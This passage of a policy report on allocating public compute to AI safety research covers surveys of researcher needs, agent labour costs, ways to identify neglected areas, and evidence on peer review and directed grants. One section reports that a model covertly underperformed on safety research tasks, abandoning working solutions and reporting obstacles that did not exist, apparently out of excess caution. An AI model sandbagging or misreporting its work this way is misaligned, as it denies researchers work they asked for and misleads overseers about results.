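All the schemes described so far give researchers compute, whoever picks the topic. A government that issues compute vouchers will learn how much compute researchers use when it is free, but not whether they would rather have had an engineer, access to a closed model or the cash. Strategic allocation also depends on whether compute is what researchers lack. In the two-area model, directing compute to the neglected area did harm when that area had too few people to use it.

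### What AI researchers said in 2022

The main survey on this question is more than four years old. In mid-2022 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, wrote to about 31,000 people in the US who had published in leading AI journals and conferences or held AI jobs in industry. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses, a response rate below 2%. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in companies.

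About 90% of respondents said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. Respondents could rate every factor highly, so a question about money was a better test. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth said they would first buy compute.

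Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute, though 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

These answers may understate how much a lack of compute limits research. People without compute learn to choose topics that don't need it, and may then report no shortage. One respondent deliberately chose such topics and thought they offered several lifetimes of projects. A funder would want to know whether more compute would have led that person to different research.

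Concern about future compute rose with current use, however, and the academics who used the most were the most worried group. CSET warned that large-scale public compute could therefore widen the gap between heavy and light users, since heavy users have the most reason to apply. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023. But many of the people who need large machines work at those universities, so the figures don't prove that others were shut out.

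CSET also asked respondents which of five kinds of government help they would find useful, allowing more than one choice. Grants came first with 325 votes, followed by compute with 268, data with 238 and technical staff with 148. Gelles and colleagues suggest that respondents like flexibility, because a grant can pay for anything and compute can at least run any calculation. One respondent wrote that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need and should give them money instead, which supports letting researchers choose but also suggests that compute vouchers are too restrictive.

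### How large the gap with companies is

Academics in the CSET survey reported about as many GPU hours on their most compute-intensive project as company researchers did, although they paid less. The two groups could still differ greatly in how much compute they used, because GPU hours don't account for chip speed. According to *$100K or 100 Days*, a paper on academic hardware, a popular desktop chip performs about 70 trillion operations a second, while a data-centre chip performs 310 trillion, more than four times as many.

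CSET also compared typical researchers, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues compared the largest models and found academics far behind. Both findings can be true because many company researchers never train a very large model. A funder deciding whether to support experiments that only work at large scale needs to know about the few who do.

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024), the source of Allen and Taufer's figures on academics' GPUs, also surveyed researchers' satisfaction with their computing clusters. Two-thirds of respondents rated it three out of five or lower, which the paper takes to mean that some experiments they wanted to run were too expensive. The survey ran for three weeks in April 2024 and spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels. Researchers frustrated with their equipment were probably more likely to answer.

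Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest. CSET finished collecting answers four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Allen and Taufer, the training compute of notable AI models doubles roughly every five months. If that pace continued after April 2024, training compute had grown about sixtyfold by October 2026. In that case, a cluster that was only disappointing in 2024 may now be useless for some research questions.

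More compute may still not produce better research. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language processing conferences. Only 5,360 of 13,921 papers stated both the type and the number of GPUs used, so most lacked even this basic record. Scholarly impact is also a poor measure of safety value, since a test that stops one dangerous release may attract few citations.

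### What safety researchers have said since

Recent evidence suggests that safety research is short mainly of people and time. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Even organisations with money could not take on many junior researchers, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality of supervision falls.

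The field has no matching shortage of beginners. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but still projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026. Vouchers could let some of them continue working without a job at a safety organisation, but could not provide a supervisor to tell them when an experiment is badly designed. The MATS interviews covered talent and hiring, so they can't show whether compute is even scarcer. Some interviewees did want trainees to practise on shared clusters with large codebases, which would require both compute and engineers.

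*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed experts in AI safety and ethics about research that involves human participants. The experts ranked lack of time as the biggest resource problem, followed by funding and access to participants. Such studies need little computing, so the ranking doesn't show what people who train models lack.

*Expert Survey* (2025), a report on research priorities, suggests that important reliability and security research may not happen because of a shortage of specialists or of access to advanced AI systems. It proposes scholarships, waived fees for poorer research groups, and access to models before release. The report does not rank one shortage above the other.

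None of these studies asked safety researchers to choose between compute, staff, model access and cash. A government could test how much they value compute cheaply by offering each voucher holder a choice between $25,000 of compute and a smaller, randomly set amount of cash. A researcher who takes $15,000 in cash values the compute at 60 cents on the dollar at most, while one who already planned to spend the whole grant on GPUs would turn the cash down. If most holders of large awards kept the compute and most holders of small ones took the cash, the government would know that compute was the main shortage for the first group but not the second.

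The answer would also depend on how scarce other funding was at the time. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, while the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A researcher who has just lost the grant that paid a doctoral student may prefer cash for reasons unrelated to compute.

### Access to trained models

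In a 2022 GovAI blog post, *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued that academics would increasingly need access to models companies had already trained. They expected developers to stop releasing their best models for download and offer them only through their own interfaces, or APIs, partly to make money and partly to prevent misuse. Academics could then study leading systems without needing the money to train them or the engineers to run them.

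The argument rests partly on cost. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, then a leading language model, had used fewer than 10,000 prompts and 10,000 replies of about 20 tokens each. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, those 400,000 tokens cost $24, which they rounded up to "less than $100". They assumed the US had about 19,000 doctoral students in AI. Giving each of them $500, enough for five such studies, would cost $9.5 million, about as much as training one large model of the time.

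They wanted NAIRR to host models itself, and to let researchers spend their compute budgets on models hosted elsewhere. The platform would also let researchers train models further and, in time, study their internals remotely without the weights being released. They thought the hardest problem was persuading companies to take part, and suggested paying them or offering strong security.

The 2022 bias study would cost even less today if the model replied without reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, launched at $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. At those prices, the study would cost $12. Recent models often reason at length before they reply, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning per reply would add $1,000. The total would still be only about 4% of a $25,000 voucher, so researchers running simple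 tests of closed models are more likely to be short of time than compute.

Money also can't buy every kind of access. The public version of Astra refuses to write working cyberattacks, and OpenAI gives security specialists wider access through a separate programme. A team that wants to test what the model could do without its safeguards needs OpenAI's permission.

Companies have begun to give academics ordinary access to their models. OpenAI is offering 100,000 academic researchers free use of ChatGPT's most advanced models. This helps with reading, coding and small tests, but a chat subscription may not suit an experiment that sends a model thousands of automated requests.

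Free access can also go unused. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that offer academics subscriptions, credits or compute, including the NAIRR pilot. Seven reported no measure of use or results, and six did not state how long access lasted. Lavinda had received a 25-person workspace from an AI company, but university policy required a review even of free tools. Eighteen days after requesting one, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case, but a voucher office that counted awards would have recorded it as a success.

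### The price of AI labour

The bias study examined a model. Many researchers now also use AI agents to write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs, which has changed what a research budget has to cover.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That comes to $528,000 over 220 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, or about $5 million a year. Use is also rising quickly, as the September edition gave a median of just over $600 a day for mid-August.

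Public grants look small by comparison. At $2.50 per GPU hour, a full Gateway award is worth $25,000, which would cover the median OpenAI researcher's agents for about ten days. The average Alignment Project award would cover them for about a year if none of it went to salaries. Even the largest award in the UK's 2026 open access call, worth $3.5 million, would cover less than a year of use at the 90th percentile.

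The comparison shows how much AI labour a rich company uses, not how much a safety researcher needs. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, and its staff have little reason to stop adding agents when another is no longer worth $50. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, and most of the people it counts do not work on safety. Multiplying one month's figure by 220 days also assumes that use and prices stay steady, but ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that one index of token prices fell from over $2 per million in June 2026 to 99 cents in early September.

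The figures do not measure what the money achieved either. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

A better sign of value is what researchers would give up. OpenAI asked its research staff what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the number of respondents as 101. They work at a company with so much compute that losing 30% may hurt less than it would at a university with four GPUs per person. Still, nobody has asked safety researchers outside companies a similar question.

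Compute and talent are no longer fully separate needs, because AI can do some of the work of skilled staff. Many of CSET's respondents wanted to hire more programmers, and could now buy some of that work with API credits. A team with time on a public supercomputer could run an open model there as its agent, but this would leave fewer chips for the experiments the agent launches. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit on progress as other obstacles shrink.

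Agents are less able to replace the senior people whom MATS found scarce. At OpenAI in October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for running models at scale. Even finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes. MATS's interviewees found that experienced engineers spot bad AI-written code, while beginners often accept it and have to rewrite it later.

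Ideas still come mostly from people. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind their part of the company's latest models, though AI helped carry them out. One colleague who works on the first stage of training doubted that humans would keep this advantage for long. For now, API credits will probably do more for a field that has many tested ideas but too few programmers than for one that does not yet know what to try.

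### Whether purchased labour becomes safety work

A safety team also needs agents that perform as well on safety research as on other work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse on safety research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account that staff had noticed Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist, usually without saying that it was holding back.

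OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The tasks in each pair differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

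If real projects followed the same ratio, it would take $528,000 of AI labour to finish as much safety work as $330,000 would finish of capability work. The true loss is uncertain because the tests used difficult tasks rather than a sample of normal work. OpenAI found that in everyday use, Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to secretly withhold help in only 0.25% of safety requests, about twice the rate for capability requests. That figure is a minimum, because in the tests Astra usually underperformed without writing down such a decision.

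A misleading result may be a bigger problem than the wasted money. A researcher who doesn't know that the agent held back may conclude that a promising method has failed, and publish that result. If other groups trust it, they will avoid the method too.

OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation, and found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. The gap almost disappeared when OpenAI excluded every case in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt, and it grew by half when the model was told to be careful. The gap is therefore probably larger for topics that resemble misuse, such as training a model to evade monitoring, than for a proof about oversight. Two safety teams could get very different amounts of work from equal credits.

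Switching models can help. One OpenAI project on sabotage by AI systems made no progress for days with Astra, then progressed quickly with a different model. Researchers can switch this way only if their credits work with more than one company, which is a reason to prefer vouchers accepted by several providers over credits donated by one. Researchers could also test an agent on a few tasks with known answers, worded both as safety research and as ordinary engineering, before trusting it with a long project.

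## Whether funders can identify neglected areas

A funder who wants to direct compute to neglected areas has to find them first. Nobody can directly observe what an extra GPU hour would achieve, so funders can count papers, ask experts, or compare the paper counts with the experts' answers.

### Counting papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. It puts each paper into the category that fits it best. Training models on human feedback accounted for 31 papers, and the study of models' internals for 19. Only one paper dealt with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as deceptiveness, so that they can test remedies.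 The companies had published nothing on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or on control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer.

A low count may only mean that companies keep their work private, perhaps because they don't want to help attackers or competitors, or don't bother to write a paper. So Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research, through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. Training on human feedback, for example, began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues concluded that companies would probably continue to do little research on three topics: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and "safety by design", which includes building systems whose behaviour researchers can prove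 in advance.

These counts are now mainly of historical interest. Control had no company papers in July 2024, but less than a year later *Expert Survey* cited Google DeepMind's endorsement of it. Small counts are also sensitive to errors. Delaney and colleagues at first left out some relevant papers because of an error in their code, and one missed paper would have doubled the count for model organisms. Paper counts also don't measure compute, since one paper may need no GPU time and another a million hours.

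### Asking experts

IAPS followed the count with the survey reported in *Expert Survey*. Between December 2024 and March 2025 it invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of safety and security research, and 53 rated at least one. About half of those who described their jobs were academics. Respondents rated only areas they knew, giving each a score from one to five on two measures:

- importance: whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage
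- tractability: whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress

IAPS multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. The next four were tests of whether models can help people make weapons of mass destruction (20.22), tests for deception and similar behaviour (20.19), monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of hacking ability (19.13). Mathematical theories of how models learn scored lowest.

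The tractability question is more relevant to a funder than a paper count because it is about what additional money would do. But respondents may have imagined spending the money on salaries. Of the 31 who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. The ratings don't show how much of the $10 million would be useful as compute.

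The ranking is based on very few answers. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a five. If one of them had given it a three, the area would have fallen to sixth. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to appear in the ranking, including every area under privacy, fairness and accountability. A funder who used the ranking as a list of priorities would leave these out only because few people had rated them.

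Respondents may also have favoured their own work. IAPS mainly invited people who had written leading papers in the areas on its list, and asked them to rate the areas they knew best. IAPS could not check for this bias because the answers were anonymous.

The experts agreed closely on some topics and disagreed sharply on others. Sixteen people rated research on finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, and their scores had a variance of only 0.29. Twelve people rated research on AI systems designed so that researchers can verify their safety, and their scores had a variance of 2.80. This second area's average importance score of 3.92 suggests mild approval, but some respondents must have scored it near the bottom and others at the top. A funder who looked only at the average would miss that disagreement, and could reasonably make a few small awards in such an area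 to find out who is right.

The survey also became outdated quickly. By the time IAPS published it in May 2025, models that reason at length before answering had raised problems it did not cover. IAPS hoped to develop a version it could update continuously.

### Comparing papers with ratings

The table sets the company papers beside the experts' rankings. The categories match only roughly, and the papers are older than the ratings.

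| Area | Company papers, 2022–24 | Expert rank of related topics, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Debate between AI systems: 32nd; feedback from AI systems: 69th |
| Models' internals | 19 | Checking that methods work: 13th; tracing features and circuits: 60th |
| Safety tests | 9 | Weapons: 2nd; deception: 3rd; hacking: 5th |
| Safety by design | 2 | Verifiable systems: 45th; formal proofs: 54th |
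| Model organisms | 1 | 22nd |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Measurement: 7th; security: 8th |
| Control | 0 | 15th |

Interactions between AI systems look like the best candidate for extra support, since the companies had published nothing on them and the experts ranked the topic highly. Safety by design is a more doubtful candidate because, although it had few papers, the experts gave it middling scores and disagreed sharply about it.

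Safety tests had more papers than most areas, yet *Expert Survey* judges that they receive too little money for their importance. If that is right, a funder looking only for areas with few papers would miss one of the best uses of compute.

How broadly a funder defines a category also matters. The experts cared much more about checking whether methods for studying models' internals work than about using those methods to trace features and circuits. A funder who reserved compute for "interpretability" could end up mostly supporting the tracing work.

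### Why an area may have few papers

A field may be small because it is overlooked, too hard or not worth pursuing. Restricting access to AI models and securing their interfaces is probably too hard. It scored 4.75 for importance in the survey but only 2.75 for tractability, so $10 million probably would not achieve much there. The mathematics of how training settles on a solution is probably not worth pursuing, since it scored low on both measures, though only three people rated it.

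More compute could help an overlooked area, but a hard one may need a larger programme over many years, and one of low value is best left unfunded. To tell these apart, a funder could ask former researchers in the area why they left. It could also offer a few small awards and see who applies. If several capable teams propose good experiments they cannot afford, the area is probably short of compute. If nobody applies, it more likely lacks people or promising ideas.

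Researchers may also overlook an area because they cannot see how it fits with other people's work. UK AISI argues that the most useful alignment research depends on what others are doing, and that these connections are hard to spot. Researchers therefore choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and leave gaps between them.

### How AISI set the Alignment Project's agenda

AISI's alignment team looks for neglected areas by sketching safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. The team takes a proposed safety method, lists the claims a developer would have to defend, and marks those that lack support. It then tries to turn each unsupported claim into a separate problem that an outside specialist, such as a complexity theorist, can work on without mastering the whole argument.

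It began with debate, a method in which AI systems argue and criticise each other's claims, and training rewards honest, accurate answers. A developer would have to show that:

1. training has taught the systems to play the debate game well
2. the game rewards correct answers when they play it well
3. they will behave in much the same way once people are using them
4. correct answers most of the time are enough for safety

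A known problem with the second claim is that a dishonest system may be able to construct an argument so complex that an honest system would need exponentially longer to refute it. This gives theorists a precise question to work on. According to UK AISI, there are already enough open problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

The method shows what is missing from a plan, but not whether the plan is the right one. The team says it started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to keep it safe, whereas an honest one could help with further safety research. The team also thinks honesty is easier to define than other goals. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems would be useful to work on anyway.

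The Alignment Project's published agenda reflects this work, and many of its alignment questions concern debate and related methods. Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, says that the AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". Hilton's introduction does not measure how underrated the areas are or rank them. AISI says outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser, will guide the project's direction. Goldwasser and another adviser, Andrea Lincoln, publicly favour methods with provable guarantees, which the alignment team also favours. So AISI explains much better how it finds gaps within an approach than how it weighed one area against another.

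The IAPS survey cannot show whether AISI chose well. Its respondents ranked debate only 32nd, but a community's opinions are poor evidence of what that community underrates. AISI could test its judgement by publishing a forecast of what each area will achieve in two years, then comparing it with the results.

### How well reviewers judge projects

The evidence on how well funders choose individual projects is far better, and most of it comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each grant application a percentile score, with lower scores for better proposals. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with the later output of more than 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. After accounting for the applicant's publications, career stage and university, they found that a score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer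 papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this range, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in output. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If NIH funded only the better-scoring half of these projects, a project in the top half by citations would have a 58% chance of being funded. Even among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

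The two results are compatible. Output varies so much between grants that a funder can learn little about any one of them from a clear difference in the average. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of two or better earned more citations than the rest. So reviewers can pick out a few exceptional proposals, but their ranking of the other good ones means very little.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and then let NIH choose among them by lot or according to its own priorities. The second option is relevant to public compute because, if two proposals are sound, choosing one in a neglected area over a slightly higher-scoring one in a popular area probably reduces expected quality very little. The weakness of peer review is therefore not a reason to reject strategic allocation, though it does not show that the funder's priorities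 are right.

### Why choosing between fields is different

An NIH score shows where a proposal ranks among those that one panel read. NIH has about 200 panels, and Li and Agha mainly compared grants that the same panel had judged in the same year. If a cancer panel and a heart disease panel each give a proposal a score of five, both proposals rank near the top of those their own panel read. The scores don't show which disease should get more money, and they wouldn't even if reviewers judged perfectly within each field. Citation counts don't help much either, because 100 citations may be ordinary in one field and exceptional in another.

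Choosing a field is in one way easier than choosing individual projects. A funder who supports 50 projects in an area needs to know only roughly how well they will do together, not which will succeed, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. But the projects can also share a mistake. If research on interacting AI systems assumed that companies would use those systems in ways they never did, most of it would lose value at once.

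A funder with applications from several areas could compare the proposals closest to the cut-off in each. Suppose it has funded 20 projects on models' internals and three on interactions between AI systems. It could show a mixed panel the weakest funded proposals from the first group and the strongest rejected ones from the second, and ask which the panel would rather fund. If the panel mostly preferred the rejected proposals, the funder should move some compute to the second area. This is a better test than comparing the average quality of each area, because the next award would go to a proposal near the cut-off. The panel's own preferences would still affect the answer, and the test doesn't work for an area where nobody has applied.

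### What trials of lotteries have found

Drawing lots among good proposals, known as partial randomisation, should do little harm if reviewers cannot rank them reliably, but there is little evidence that it helps much. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research funding works, reports on its simulations and trials in *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025). It judged the evidence too weak to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. UKRI still built a lottery into the 2026 AI open access call, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid false precision rather than to find better projects.

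New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries to award grants since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used these lotteries to compare similar winners and losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, but the plausible range was 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. The study tested whether funding helps researchers, so it doesn't show whether a lottery selects better projects than a panel.

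The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began using partial randomisation in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggests that this could make the winners more varied in ethnicity and institution. But Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities had also applied, so the draw may explain only part of the change in who wins. These results do not show whether lotteries widen the range of topics, as Avin's simulations suggest they might.

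### What trials of review by applicants have found

Having applicants review one another cut about three months from the process in UKRI's trial, making it 53% to 65% quicker than usual. The UK Metascience Unit measured how consistent the scores were on a scale from zero to one, and found 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal and 0.7 with nine. In the AI open access call, each applicant reviews up to five proposals, so each proposal should get about five reviews. The standard formula for averaging ratings gives a consistency of about 0.5 for five reviews, which is too low for a precise ranking. Sorting proposals into three broad tiers, as UKRI does, makes better use of such scores.

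*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. Applicants and a conventional panel assessed the same 140 proposals for research in the humanities and cultural studies. The applicants chose ten and the panel chose eleven, but only three proposals were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance.

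The applicants' choices were also unstable. When Butters and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, only about five or six of the ten winners kept their places on average. Differences between reviewers accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for only 9%. The applicants and the panel agreed more about which proposals were worth considering. According to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, a summary by the research institute that ran the evaluation, eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage. The trial compared choices rather than finished research, so it cannot show which group chose better.

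The method has a drawback for neglected areas because the applicants are the reviewers. If 45 of the 50 teams that answer a call for safety proposals study models' internals, they will write most of the reviews of the other five teams' proposals. They may score an unfamiliar project low because they cannot judge it. A funder could guarantee each proposal at least two reviewers from its own area, but in a field of five teams those reviewers would probably be friends or rivals of the team they review.

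### Who has time to review

Funders of safety research also have few people to read proposals. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* allowed one week between the Alignment Project's deadline and the results of the first stage. At 20 minutes each, reading the 800 or more applications once would take about 270 hours, or a full week for seven people. Reviewers on that schedule could reject poor applications but would not have time to learn about an unfamiliar field.

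FAR.AI, a non-profit that funds and carries out safety research, considers only grant applicants nominated by experts with a strong record. According to its *Grantmaking* page, this is because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. Its grant programme has $12 million from Open Philanthropy, so a shortage of reviewers can limit a funder even when it has money to give. The restriction was still in place in mid-2026, though FAR.AI planned to open public calls "soon".

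Nominations save time because someone trustworthy has already judged the researcher. They work worst in neglected areas, where the experts who nominate may not know the best people. A complexity theorist who has never worked on AI could solve one of AISI's problems, but is unlikely to be nominated. An open call could reach that person, provided the funder had someone who could assess the proposal.

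## Whether directed grants change what researchers study

A funder that has found a neglected area still has to get people to work on it. Specialists already in the area may apply for the compute and do more of the same research. Researchers from other areas may move into it to win a grant, which is what a field of five people needs most. Others will keep doing the same work but describe it in the funder's terms.

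### The price of moving a medical scientist

The best estimates of what it costs to get a scientist to change topics come from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money scientists would want in exchange for switching topics.

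NIH issues some of the calls because Congress has requested work on particular diseases. NIH staff told Myers that they also use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. NIH was therefore often trying to draw scientists towards topics they liked less, as a funder of neglected safety research would be.

To measure how far each call lay from a scientist's earlier work, Myers used an algorithm that scores the similarity of two medical texts. For each topic the texts share, the algorithm measures how heavily each text uses it, multiplies the two measures together, and divides the result by how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. The similarity score is the sum over all shared topics. At the same level of use, a topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, so two papers on the same obscure virus count as much closer than two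 papers on cancer.

The study then compared these scores with the money on offer, the likely number of competitors and whether each scientist applied. If scientists whose work lies close to a call are as likely to apply for $2 million as scientists one step further away are to apply for $8 million, the price of that step is the extra $6 million.

Myers estimated that scientists would want about four times as much expected funding (grant size multiplied by the chance of winning) to choose a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. That is a small change, roughly the difference, for a team that had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing one against a monkey relative of HIV. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, puts the extra cost at $1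 million a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), written for a general audience, Myers estimated that changing a scientist's work by 30% would cost about $4 million, more than NIH awards through any of its common grants.

The size of a call's budget affected which scientists applied, but its fit with their past work mattered much more, according to the American Economic Association, which published Myers's study. Targeted calls therefore mostly attract scientists who already work on similar topics. They can still be good value, because the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, and Myers thinks this may more than make up for the extra cost.

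Myers estimated the effect of winning a grant by using a quirk of the NIH system. One panel judges a proposal's quality, but the institute responsible for the disease funds it, so two equally good proposals can have different chances if one institute has a tighter budget. Among scientists with such proposals, winners published more than losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

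### What the price means for compute

At $2.50 per GPU hour, $1 million a year would buy 400,000 GPU hours, or 40 full Gateway awards. The $4 million for a 30% change would buy 1.6 million hours, more than the largest award in the UK's 2026 open access call. Even these amounts may be too low, because they assume that researchers value a GPU hour at its full price. Researchers cannot pay salaries with compute, so someone who would need to hire a specialist before changing topic might turn down any number of hours.

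Switching topics may also cost less in AI because GPUs are not tied to a topic. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and a new subject may require several. An AI group can use the same GPUs to trace a model's internals one month and train a deceptive model the next. GPU hours don't remove the other obstacles to switching, which are the time it takes to learn new methods, the loss of a reputation built elsewhere, and the researcher's own tastes.

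Compute alone will therefore probably draw researchers into a neglected area if they already have a salary, work close to that area and lack only computing power. A group that studies the internals of small models might start testing whether its methods work on large ones, but a complexity theorist is unlikely to take up AI safety just to get free GPU time.

Myers's estimates also suggest that few people would move to neglected areas for a 50% voucher bonus, because it is far smaller than a fourfold increase. In the two-area model, the total value would then be closer to 13.04, the total if nobody moves, than to 13.75, the total if ten people move.

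Myers was surprised that almost no major funder pays for researchers to switch topics, for example through grants solely to let a laboratory change its focus. A government that wanted to attract new researchers to a small area of AI safety could offer them six months' salary and a small compute award, and judge them on whether they had learned the methods rather than on papers.

### Applicants who moved without winning

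A funding call may influence people who never receive its money. In *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, Mancuso and Broström (2023) studied 21 themed calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. They compared the wording of each call with the papers that applicants published in the five years before and after it. They did the same for Swedish researchers with similar records who had not applied.

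Applicants' work moved towards the topic of the call by 12% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants' work did. Winners moved very slightly less than losers, but the difference could easily be chance. Mancuso and Broström think that writing an application gives researchers new collaborators and ideas, which they then pursue with other money. They see a directed grant as rather like a prize, because it also influences people who compete for it and lose.

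Applicants may instead have been turning towards the topic for reasons unrelated to the call. Before the call, their work had followed the same trend as non-applicants' work, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study included only 152 winning applications, so it could also have missed a modest benefit from winning. Its results differ from Myers's finding that winners moved more than losers, but the two studies cover different fields and measure similarity in different ways.

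A compute call might have less effect on unsuccessful applicants than the Swedish calls did. A Swedish materials scientist who missed one grant could apply for another, but a team that loses a bid for a million GPU hours has very few other places to get them, so it may shrink the experiment or drop it.

British evidence also suggests that the effects are small and temporary. Madsen and Nielsen, in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, matched researchers with themed grants to similar researchers whose grants left the topic open. Their sample of 10,475 people covered physics, engineering and bioscience. Those with themed grants changed their interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their old subjects after their grants ended.

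If researchers return to their old subjects when a grant ends, whether that matters depends on what the funder wants. A team that spends a year finding out whether a safety method works on large models has answered that question, even if it then returns to its old subject. A funder that wants to build up a field would need to renew its support for several years, and most compute awards are much shorter, such as the Gateway award, which lasts three months.

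### Direction in wartime

During the Second World War, the US government redirected research on a scale that no peacetime funding call has approached. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, started and managed dozens of programmes. Gross and Sampat (2020) observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the wartime effort usually cite the atomic bomb project, which was only one part of it.

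The office made it worthwhile for universities and companies to lend their best people. It paid overheads at 50% for universities and 100% for companies, and often let companies keep the patents on their inventions, reserving only a free licence for military use. It also coordinated the work closely, and in the penicillin programme it passed information between research groups while protecting the companies' trade secrets.

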